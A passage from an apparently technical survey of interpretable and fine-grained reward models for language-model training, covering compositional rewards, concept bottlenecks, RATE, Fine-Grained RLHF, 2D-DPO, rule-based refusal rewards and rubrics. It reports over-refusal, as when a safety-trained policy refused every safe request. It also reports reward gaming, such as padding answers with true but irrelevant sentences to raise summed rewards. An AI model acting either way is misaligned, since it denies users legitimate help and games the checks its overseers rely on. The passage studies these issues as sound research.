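| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The GPT-3.5 version had at most 16 answers to choose from, so its correlations come from a much easier test. The two Flan-T5-XL models are a fairer comparison, and the compositional one did far better. Its win rate was clearly higher on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP could easily be due to chance. The win rates also measure Claude 2's preferences rather than accuracy on held-out human comparisons.

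The helpfulness score alone gives most of the gain in win rate. With only that score, the Flan-T5-XL version won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, 11.9 points more than the ordinary model. The full version, with all 14 inputs, led the ordinary model by 15.4 points. It won 74.2% of the time and a version with six aspects won 75.4%, with standard errors of three to four points. The main advantage seems to come from getting scores from a pretrained model instead of training a model on a small set of comparisons. The reward model that stood in for true preference won 82.9%, so an ordinary reward model trained on enough data can do at least as well.

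### The same comparisons, but different weights

Go and colleagues fitted both compositional models to the same human comparisons from HH-RLHF, but several of the weights came out very differently.

| Aspect | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5-XL scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
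| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The comparisons were the same, so people's values can't explain the differences. The two language models score the aspects differently. Many aspects also overlap, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, so weight can shift between them with little effect on the predictions. The weights on detail and factuality are more stable, but a reader who saw only one column could easily draw the wrong conclusion about readability.

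Calling a reward model interpretable can therefore mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a person can read its scores, that the scores cause the reward, or that the weights match what people value.

### Concept bottlenecks make the scores cause the reward

In a compositional model, the scores cause the reward by construction. The same is true of the network trained in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025). It first predicts ten named concepts, such as honesty and readability, and then computes the reward from those predictions alone, using weights that depend on the prompt. The structure resembles ArmoRM's, but here every pair of answers has a label for all ten concepts, because GPT-4o judged which answer was better on each one.

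Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so the network also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The team used these estimates to request the labels they expected to reduce uncertainty most. The network learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, but it became no better at predicting the preferred answer.

Even high accuracy at that task would be little evidence that the ten concepts account for human choices. Laguna and colleagues created each preference label from a weighted sum of the ten concept labels, so the concepts were bound to explain the preferences. The experiment does show that a network can learn such a structure from fewer labels.

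A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that a score measures what its name describes. If tone helps predict the winner, training can encode information about tone in the score labelled "honesty". Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found this kind of leakage in concept bottlenecks. The score would still causally affect the reward, but its name would mislead readers.

### People reading and editing the weights

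In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a preference model had inferred about them. A language model first listed reasons for choosing either option in many pairs of moral dilemmas or films, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three groups, participants saw three of the preference model's inferences after each choice, for example that they liked humour in films. One of these groups could remove wrong inferences, and the other could change them on a five-level scale.

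The edits produce a target θ̄ for the person's weights θ, which enters the usual loss on their choices as a penalty:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The last term pulls the weights towards the person's edits, but enough contrary choices can outweigh it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model was not trained on. The last two rows compare each model with the same model without the edits.

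| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Participants removed wrong inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Participants changed the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Editing helped in three of four cases. In the fourth, participants preferred the edited profile of their taste in films by a wide margin, even though it predicted their choices no better than the unedited one. People's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

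This study comes closest to showing that people can correct a reward model better when they can read its aspects, but it does not establish it. Its models predicted one person's choices and were not used to train a policy. The edits also gave the model more information, and no comparison group spent the same time making extra choices instead. Such a group matters because the advantage of editing was largest after a few choices and shrank as people made more. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness and actionability, but did not test them with people. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

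### Does changing a quality change the reward?

Most reward models have no named scores to read, but an experimenter can still test whether a quality affects the reward. Simply comparing the average rewards of helpful and unhelpful answers is not enough, because the helpful ones may also be longer or better formatted. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, have a language model rewrite each answer to change one quality and nothing else. Since the rewriter usually changes other things too, they have it rewrite the result again to restore the original quality, then compare the two rewrites. For an answer y that has the quality, the estimated effect is

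$$\delta = R\big(\text{quality removed, then restored}\big) - R\big(\text{quality removed}\big)$$

To test the method on a case with a known answer, the team added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the simpler estimates drifted away from zero.

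The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that the effect of those changes on the reward doesn't depend on the quality being tested. These assumptions are plausible for typos but less certain for helpfulness, because rewriting an answer to be less helpful may delete facts that the second rewrite can't restore.

On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from how people measured it. The company NCSOFT designed one of these models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that the new model reduced the length bias less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

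RATE measures the effect on the reward, not on a policy trained with it. RATE could also test the scores in a compositional model. For instance, rewriting an answer to sound more confident should leave its factuality score unchanged.

### What probing can find

A reward model can respond to a quality only if it represents that quality. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for such representations in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of an answer to predict human labels for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer aspects. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per aspect and a hard version with three.

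The best model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for the baseline. About 40% of the gain on the easy version came from harmlessness. No reward model ranked high on all six aspects.

Some of the scores may reveal little about the models. Five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version. This would happen if their classifiers always chose the more common label.

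Probing also can't show that a reward model uses the information in its representations. A classifier might detect verbosity in the representation even if the final layer, which computes the reward, doesn't use it. Huo and colleagues found that MRMBench scores correlated above 0.8 with the win rates of policies trained on the same reward models. But the ten reward models in that test differed in base model and amount of training data, and more data could have improved both the scores and the win rates without one causing the other.

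The representations may still help identify training examples to skip. In another experiment, the team skipped training examples whose representations were far from those of the labelled answers. This raised a policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. These win rates come from a single training seed.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

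It is harder to test whether the weights match people's values, because there is more than one way to find out what people value. Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. Its 1,396 participants said how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. If stated priorities matched ratings, people who called factuality especially important would reward it more than others did.

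The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality. The figures below are in rating points on a 100-point scale, averaged over seven qualities. A positive figure means people gave more weight to the qualities they had called important.

| Measure of each quality | Match with stated priorities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A text feature, such as names and numbers per 100 words for factuality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
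| Twelve text features, weighted to predict perceived quality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's view of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The names and numbers in an answer had almost no relation to how factual people found it, so the first row uses a poor measure and is weak evidence that people don't know what they value. In the last row, stated priorities predict ratings to some extent. The measure there describes a model's general reputation rather than the answer being rated, and models with a good reputation for one quality usually had one for the others. But this relationship disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so general reputation can't explain all of it.

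A weight in a compositional model has the same ambiguity. If helpfulness gets a low weight, people may care little about it, or the language model may be bad at scoring it. We can't distinguish these explanations from the comparisons alone.

Adding people's stated priorities to a general model of their ratings also did not detectably improve its predictions of which answers they would prefer, whereas using a better general model improved them by 1.11 percentage points. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. A developer who wants to set a weight for verbosity may therefore learn more by asking about length directly than by asking people to rank abstract qualities.

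### Explanations without a fixed list

A list of aspects can also leave out what drives the reward. Of the features Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, response length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey had not asked about it. Five such features, including formatting and the language of refusals, explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven chosen to match the survey.

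*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices in its own words. GPT-4o writes the first explanations, each naming a behaviour that is more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer. The explainer learns from these and then writes its own. To test each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. DPO then trains the explainer to write explanations that pass.

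After this training, 38–48% of explanations passed in both directions, depending on the explainer and the reward model. GPT-4o's own explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from a method with a fixed list passed 19–23% of the time. Open-ended explanations did better, but most still failed. One explainer's descriptions correctly predicted the reward model's choice 91.6% of the time, yet only 48.4% passed the rewriting test. A description may predict the choice by naming a feature of the winning answer, even if that feature did not cause the choice.

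He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They found six suspicious habits, including a preference for padding and for needlessly assertive wording. They added the features these habits favored to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answers. On a reward-hacking benchmark, one model's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the discovered habits account for only part of the gain. Language models also did most of the finding and filtering, so this isn't evidence that people can correct a reward model by reading explanations.

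Reward basis decomposition goes further and starts without words. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, take the internal representation e(x, y) from an existing reward model and learn person u's reward from comparisons:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

V contains a small set of learned directions, w̄ contains the weights that everyone shares for them, and δ_u contains each person's own adjustments to those weights. On one dataset, the shared part predicted new comparisons about three points better than the original reward model did, but the personal adjustments did not measurably improve the predictions. The method did recover individual preferences that the team had planted in artificial data, though it could have missed weaker or more complicated ones.

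To interpret the shared direction, however, the team had to compare it with eleven named concepts, which meant relying on a fixed list again. The matches were weak, and each concept's own direction, which the team derived from example texts, changed depending on which language model wrote them. For repetition, two sets of examples that both looked correct gave partly opposite directions.

Defenders of a fixed list can reply that open-ended explanations are harder to train on. A fixed list scores every answer on the same scales, so a developer can fit a regression model, change a weight or reject answers below a threshold. An explanation of why one answer beat another gives no score for a third answer, and the next pair may need a different explanation. To train a reward model on their explanations, He and colleagues first had to turn them into new pairs of answers.

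A compromise is to discover the aspects first and then keep the list fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for dilemmas and films. They gathered reasons from many pairs, then scored every option on the same ten dimensions. When training a model, the list would need regular updates, because the model may learn ways to raise its reward that did not appear in the original answers.

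## Fine-Grained RLHF and 2D-DPO: rating parts of an answer

So far, each rating has applied to a whole answer. A low factuality score shows that an answer contains an error, but not which sentence is wrong. Fine-Grained RLHF, from 2023, trains with PPO on ratings that also record the location of each fault, and 2D-DPO, from 2025, does the same with DPO. Both methods introduce aspects and locations at the same time, so telling which of the two helps requires ablations.

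### What the annotators marked

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used questions paired with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small older model, on 1,000 answers written by people. The fine-tuned model then answered the other 2,853 training questions, and crowd workers marked three kinds of error in its answers.

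| Error | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Workers could highlight any stretch of text, and they rarely chose exactly the same boundaries. They agreed much more often on whether a given clause or sentence contained an error, so Wu's team used clauses and sentences as its units. The agreement rates in the table are not corrected for chance. About half the clauses used to train the relevance model contained an error, so correcting for chance would give a kappa of roughly 0.66 for relevance.

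Each kind of error has its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The completeness model is a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of answers, which the team ranked automatically using the workers' corrections. A reward model trained on people's overall comparisons picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that whole answers are harder to judge, but the automatically ranked pairs may also have had cleaner labels.

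### How the scores enter PPO

Ordinary PPO gives the reward model's score at the last token of the answer. In Fine-Grained RLHF, reward model k divides the answer into L_k segments and gives a score at the last token of each one, T_j^k. The reward at token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

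The last term is the usual KL penalty. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

In an invented example, a user asks why bread dough rises, and the policy gives a three-sentence answer. The second sentence is false because yeast dies well below 80 °C, and the third is true but irrelevant. Suppose the completeness model gives the whole answer 0.5. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

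| Segment | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at its last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeast makes gas," | +0.3 | | | 0.30 |
| "and the gas lifts the dough." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.80 |
| "Yeast works fastest at 80 °C." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
| "Bread is popular in France." | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

The total is 1.25. If the policy received only that total at the end, the reward would not show that the second sentence was the problem. Here the penalty arrives as soon as the false sentence ends. PPO also passes each reward back to earlier tokens, giving less weight to those further back. At the team's setting of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places earlier gets about 36% of the reward.

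In the example, the irrelevant last sentence gets a reward of 0.2 even before completeness is counted, because the reward for being true is larger than the penalty for being irrelevant. This is a weakness, since rewards are summed over segments and a policy can therefore increase its total by adding true but irrelevant sentences.

### Detoxification: the same total reward, given earlier

Wu's team also trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Toxicity was the only aspect, so this experiment tests location alone. A classifier called Perspective scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity:

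$$R_j = \mathrm{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \mathrm{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

These rewards sum to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, because the intermediate terms cancel. Both policies therefore receive the same total reward, apart from a constant, and only the timing differs.

The team sampled four texts per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer word choice during generation, scored 0.154 and 0.136. Text from the model trained with sentence rewards was also more fluent, with a perplexity of 9.8 versus 11.8 for the single reward.

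This is good evidence that location can help, but the setting is narrow. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier supplied the rewards and the test scores. The team also tuned the two methods separately and chose a KL penalty three times as strong for the single reward, which may explain part of the gap.

### Results on long answers

For question answering, Wu and colleagues tested their method against fine-tuning and against PPO on a single reward learned from comparisons. The first two columns show the share of segments that the reward models classified as free of errors.

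| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 human answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuned on all 3,853 human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| PPO on comparisons | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

Fine-Grained RLHF has an advantage on these scores, because it trained on the reward models that produced them. But people who checked 200 answers also found fewer errors of both marked kinds in its answers than in those of the policy trained with PPO on comparisons. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a difference of only 12 answers, which could be chance.

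The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from scoring parts of the answer or from scoring aspects separately. Testing this would require training another policy on the same three aspects, but with one score per aspect for the whole answer.

Workers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers, so marking errors took about four times as long per answer. Writing an answer took 15 minutes.

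CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they first highlighted what they liked and disliked in both and gave reasons. The difference is probably small because most of the time goes on reading.

### Reward models that pull against each other

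Wu's team changed the weight on relevance and left the other two alone. In separate runs, they removed one reward model at a time.

| Change | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 (standard) | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
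| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

The last three rows come from the development set, where the standard policy scored 51.6%, 82.5% and 0.266, with an average length of 102.

Relevance and completeness conflict because background information makes an answer more complete but less direct. A policy trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages, while one trained without the factuality reward answered directly but ignored the passages and made things up. The conflict also appeared during normal training, when relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

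Changing the weight on one aspect can also affect the others. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered factuality by 5.6 points, even though the factuality weight stayed the same. A developer can use the weights to get shorter or longer answers, but has to measure all three aspects after each change.

### ALaRM: an overall reward with one aspect added

In *ALARM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid such conflicts by keeping an overall reward and adding only an aspect that usually agrees with it. They reused Wu's questions, starting policy and three reward models, and added length as a fourth candidate. The starting policy wrote two answers to each training question, and the team counted how often each candidate favoured a different answer from UltraRM-13B, the model that supplied the overall reward. This happened least often with factuality, so they kept it and dropped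 the others.

The factuality reward counts only when the overall score h is above a threshold τ, which about 30% of the starting policy's sampled answers passed. Leaving out a weight on h, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} h(x,y) & \text{if } h(x,y) \le \tau \\ h(x,y) + \sum_j \sigma\big(f_j(x,y)\big) & \text{if } h(x,y) > \tau \end{cases}$$

where f_j is the factuality score of sentence j. The function σ makes every addition positive, so passing the threshold always pays. But if f_j is +1 or −1, as in Wu's version, a true sentence adds 0.73 and a false one still adds 0.27.

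With GPT-3.5 as judge and ties excluded, ALaRM's answers won 59.1% of the time against a policy trained on the overall reward alone and 49.2% against one trained on factuality alone. They won 54.0% against a policy trained on a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, with a spread of about six points between runs. Adding the factuality reward clearly helped, but the threshold may not have improved the answers further.

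The selection rule is also doubtful. When Lai and colleagues tried each candidate in turn, GPT-3.5 slightly favoured the version with relevance, which the rule had rejected. An aspect that always agrees with the overall reward can't correct that reward's ranking of answers. If the overall reward is higher for long answers, for instance, the rule would tend to discard an aspect that scores short ones higher.

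### 2D-DPO: a grid of sentences and aspects

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) split the HelpSteer2 answers into sentences and had GPT-4o score each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate request for each aspect. This gives each answer a grid of scores, with a row for each sentence and a column for each aspect.

Five people reviewed a sample of 500 items, and the majority accepted between 85% and 99% of the scores, depending on the aspect. They judged scores GPT-4o had already given, which is a more lenient test than scoring the sentences independently. The scores for some aspects also contain little information. For example, at least 98.5% of sentences got the top score for safety, even in the rejected answers.

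A weighted sum turns each row into one score, s_k, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others. The published code then converts it into a multiplier, m_k = 1 + s_k/4. If the shorter answer has N sentences, training uses the N best sentences of the preferred answer and the N worst of the rejected one, and compares them in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\, m_k^{w}\, \ell_k^{w} - \beta\, m_k^{l}\, \ell_k^{l}\Big)\right], \qquad \ell_k = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{sentence }k} \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

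The superscripts w and l stand for the preferred and rejected answers. The code also rescales β so that the multipliers in each answer average 1. Ordinary DPO makes a single comparison that weights all the tokens of both answers equally.

In the preferred answer, a sentence scored 4 initially gets twice the upward push of a sentence scored 0. The same multiplier gives a good sentence in the rejected answer twice the downward push of a bad one, although Li and colleagues say they want the worst sentences pushed down most. Only the selection step works toward that goal, and only when the rejected answer has more sentences than the preferred one.

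The team also tested 1D-DPO, which scores each sentence on helpfulness alone. Comparing DPO with 1D-DPO shows the gain from scoring sentences separately, and comparing 1D-DPO with 2D-DPO shows the gain from adding the other four aspects. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Qwen2 7B: Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT Bench | Llama 3 8B: Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT Bench |
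|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.1 | 30.7 | 7.31 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.25 |
| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| 1D-DPO | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
| 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

On Arena Hard, rating by location added 0.4 and 0.8 points, and rating the extra aspects added 0.5 and 0.3. Each score is uncertain by about two points, so none of these gaps is strong evidence on its own. The three methods rank in the same order in all six columns, which suggests that location and aspects may each help slightly. However, 1D-DPO also uses GPT-4o's judgements, which ordinary DPO does not, so the gap between them may overstate the value of location.

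The gain was larger on a version of Llama 3 8B with no earlier preference training, where 2D-DPO scored 6.9 on Arena Hard and DPO scored 3.7. The team didn't report a 1D-DPO score for that model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adding the second dimension.

### Location alone on newer models

Location probably matters in long answers, because *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of reward models varied with the position of an error and the length of the answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested more precisely located feedback on models with three to nine billion parameters, which are much stronger than GPT-2 and T5-large but far smaller than the leading models.

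In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ordinary comparisons of whole answers, without separating aspects or rating parts. Each model scores the segments of an answer and averages the scores. In their own method, the segments are short phrases, and a new phrase starts wherever the next word is hard to predict. The table shows the results of PPO with Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters).

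| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT Bench | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1 | 31.3 | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.1 | 34.0 | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Rewarding phrases worked best, raising Llama 3 8B's Arena Hard score from 18.7 to 30.4. Rewarding sentences, as 2D-DPO does, gave no consistent gain and made answers longer. The result for phrases also depended on normalising the rewards by each phrase's position in the answer. With simpler normalisation, the AlpacaEval score fell to between 17 and 20, well below the score for a single reward.

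*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that very fine-grained rewards can make training less stable, because they spread a noisy overall judgement over tokens that mean little individually. Its method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the overall reward changes, and uses those changes to divide the reward among sentences and then among tokens. With Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o-mini judged the full method better than ordinary PPO in about 53% of cases and worse in 36.5%. Against a version that divided the reward only among sentences, the full method won 54.5% and lost 35.4%. The similar margins suggest that dividing the reward among sentences alone did little to improve the answers, although Chen's team found that it made early training steadier.

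Marking the passages that annotators dislike can also help produce better training examples. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each disliked passage, one at a time, and then trained on pairs of successive versions. In human comparisons, the resulting policy had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for training on ordinary comparisons. Training only on pairs of the original and final versions gave 1612, too close to 1634 to distinguish the two methods. The benefit seems to come mainly from having better answers to learn from, with little added by training on each local edit. Annotators showed almost no agreement on the exact passages to mark, though they were not asked to mark every fault.

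The most direct recent tests use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt and are covered in detail in the next case. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a classifier to find the tokens responsible for meeting or breaking each criterion. If the user asked for no formulas and the answer contains one, the method penalizes only the formula. Across three models, this training led to better results on instruction-following tests than training with rewards for whole answers.

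Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the criteria, the verdicts and the total credit for each criterion the same, and change only where the credit goes. For criterion j, A_j is the answer's weighted score minus the average for other answers to the same prompt. CoCA multiplies it by a weight for each token:

$$A_t = \sum_j A_j\,\omega_{j,t}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_{j,t} = 1$$

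The weight ω is higher where adding the criterion to the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities more. If an answer does well on one criterion and equally badly on another, the two credits cancel in ordinary training and the answer has no effect. CoCA can still reinforce the tokens tied to the first criterion and discourage those tied to the second.

With Qwen3 8B, CoCA improved on ordinary rubric training by an average of 4.2% across seven medical and scientific benchmarks. Zhu's team also tried using the model as its own teacher. They showed it the rubric and trained the policy to imitate the resulting token probabilities. This gives detailed guidance for every token, but it lowered the average score from 55.3 to 50.4. CoCA uses the same kind of information only to determine where the credit goes, and uses the verdicts on the criteria to determine whether that credit is positive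 or negative.

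## Rubrics as Rewards: criteria written for each prompt

The methods described so far rate every answer on the same aspects, whatever the prompt. If a doctor asks how much of a drug to give, a rater can score the answer's correctness from 0 to 4, but the guidelines for that score cannot mention the drug. With a rubric written for this prompt, a judge might instead answer yes or no to whether the answer gives the right dose, whether it warns about the main risk and whether it shows the calculation. These questions still cover correctness, safety and detail, but each one gives the judge something specific to look for.

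### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI used an early form of this method to teach models when and how to refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that human comparisons were a poor way to convey detailed rules. For instance, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere.

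The team instead wrote short propositions about an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. A language model reads the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a score φ. The list depends on whether the request calls for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal (for someone who talks of self-harm) or a full answer. Each list serves many prompts, so the method stands halfway between fixed aspects and a rubric for one prompt. A weighted sum of the scores is added to the output of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

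$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.4. The judge assigns the polite refusal a probability of 0.95 for containing an apology and 0.05 for containing judgmental language. For the preachy refusal, these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.90. With weights of 1 for the apology and −2 for judgmental language, the polite refusal gets 1.0 + 0.95 − 0.10 = 1.85, and the preachy one gets 1.4 + 0.20 − 1.80 = −0.20.

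OpenAI fitted the weights to ranked answers, but no person ranked them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers with chosen merits and faults, so the rules determined their order. For a request that deserves a firm refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The loss pushes each better answer to lead each worse one by at least a point:

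$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)\Big]$$

Each kind of request has only about 20 weights, and the team found that roughly 300 prompts per kind were enough to fit them. The team used the human labels, which covered 518 answers, only to refine the judge's instructions.

The table compares three policies trained with PPO. The second was trained with extra safety data, for which annotators rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7. The first two columns come from researchers who judged answers without knowing which model wrote them, and F1 combines those two columns. The last column comes from automatic checks on 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

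| Training data | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | No forbidden content, 790 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The rules gave a better balance than the human ratings, although the human ratings produced the safest model. The rules' lead in F1 over the helpfulness-only policy is within the margin of error, but their gain in safety is clear (last column).

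The human ratings also caused a failure that the rules avoid. In the first run, the policy refused every safe request in the test because only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal with a low rating. OpenAI had to add more low-rated refusals to these prompts and train again before making the comparison above. With rules, the judge penalises a needless refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

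However, the judge has to be good enough. Accuracy on the hand-labelled answers rose from 43.8% with the smallest judge model to 93.6% with the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4.

### A rubric for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts, half medical and half scientific. The paper comes from Scale AI, the company that collected the HelpSteer2 ratings. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. Each model worked from the question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

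In explicit aggregation, a judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it misses, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researchers chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall.

One example in the paper asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but a doctor should start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies a shortened rubric of five criteria to two invented answers. Answer A says only to give 150 mEq over four hours. Answer B explains everything well but recommends 600 mEq.

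| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
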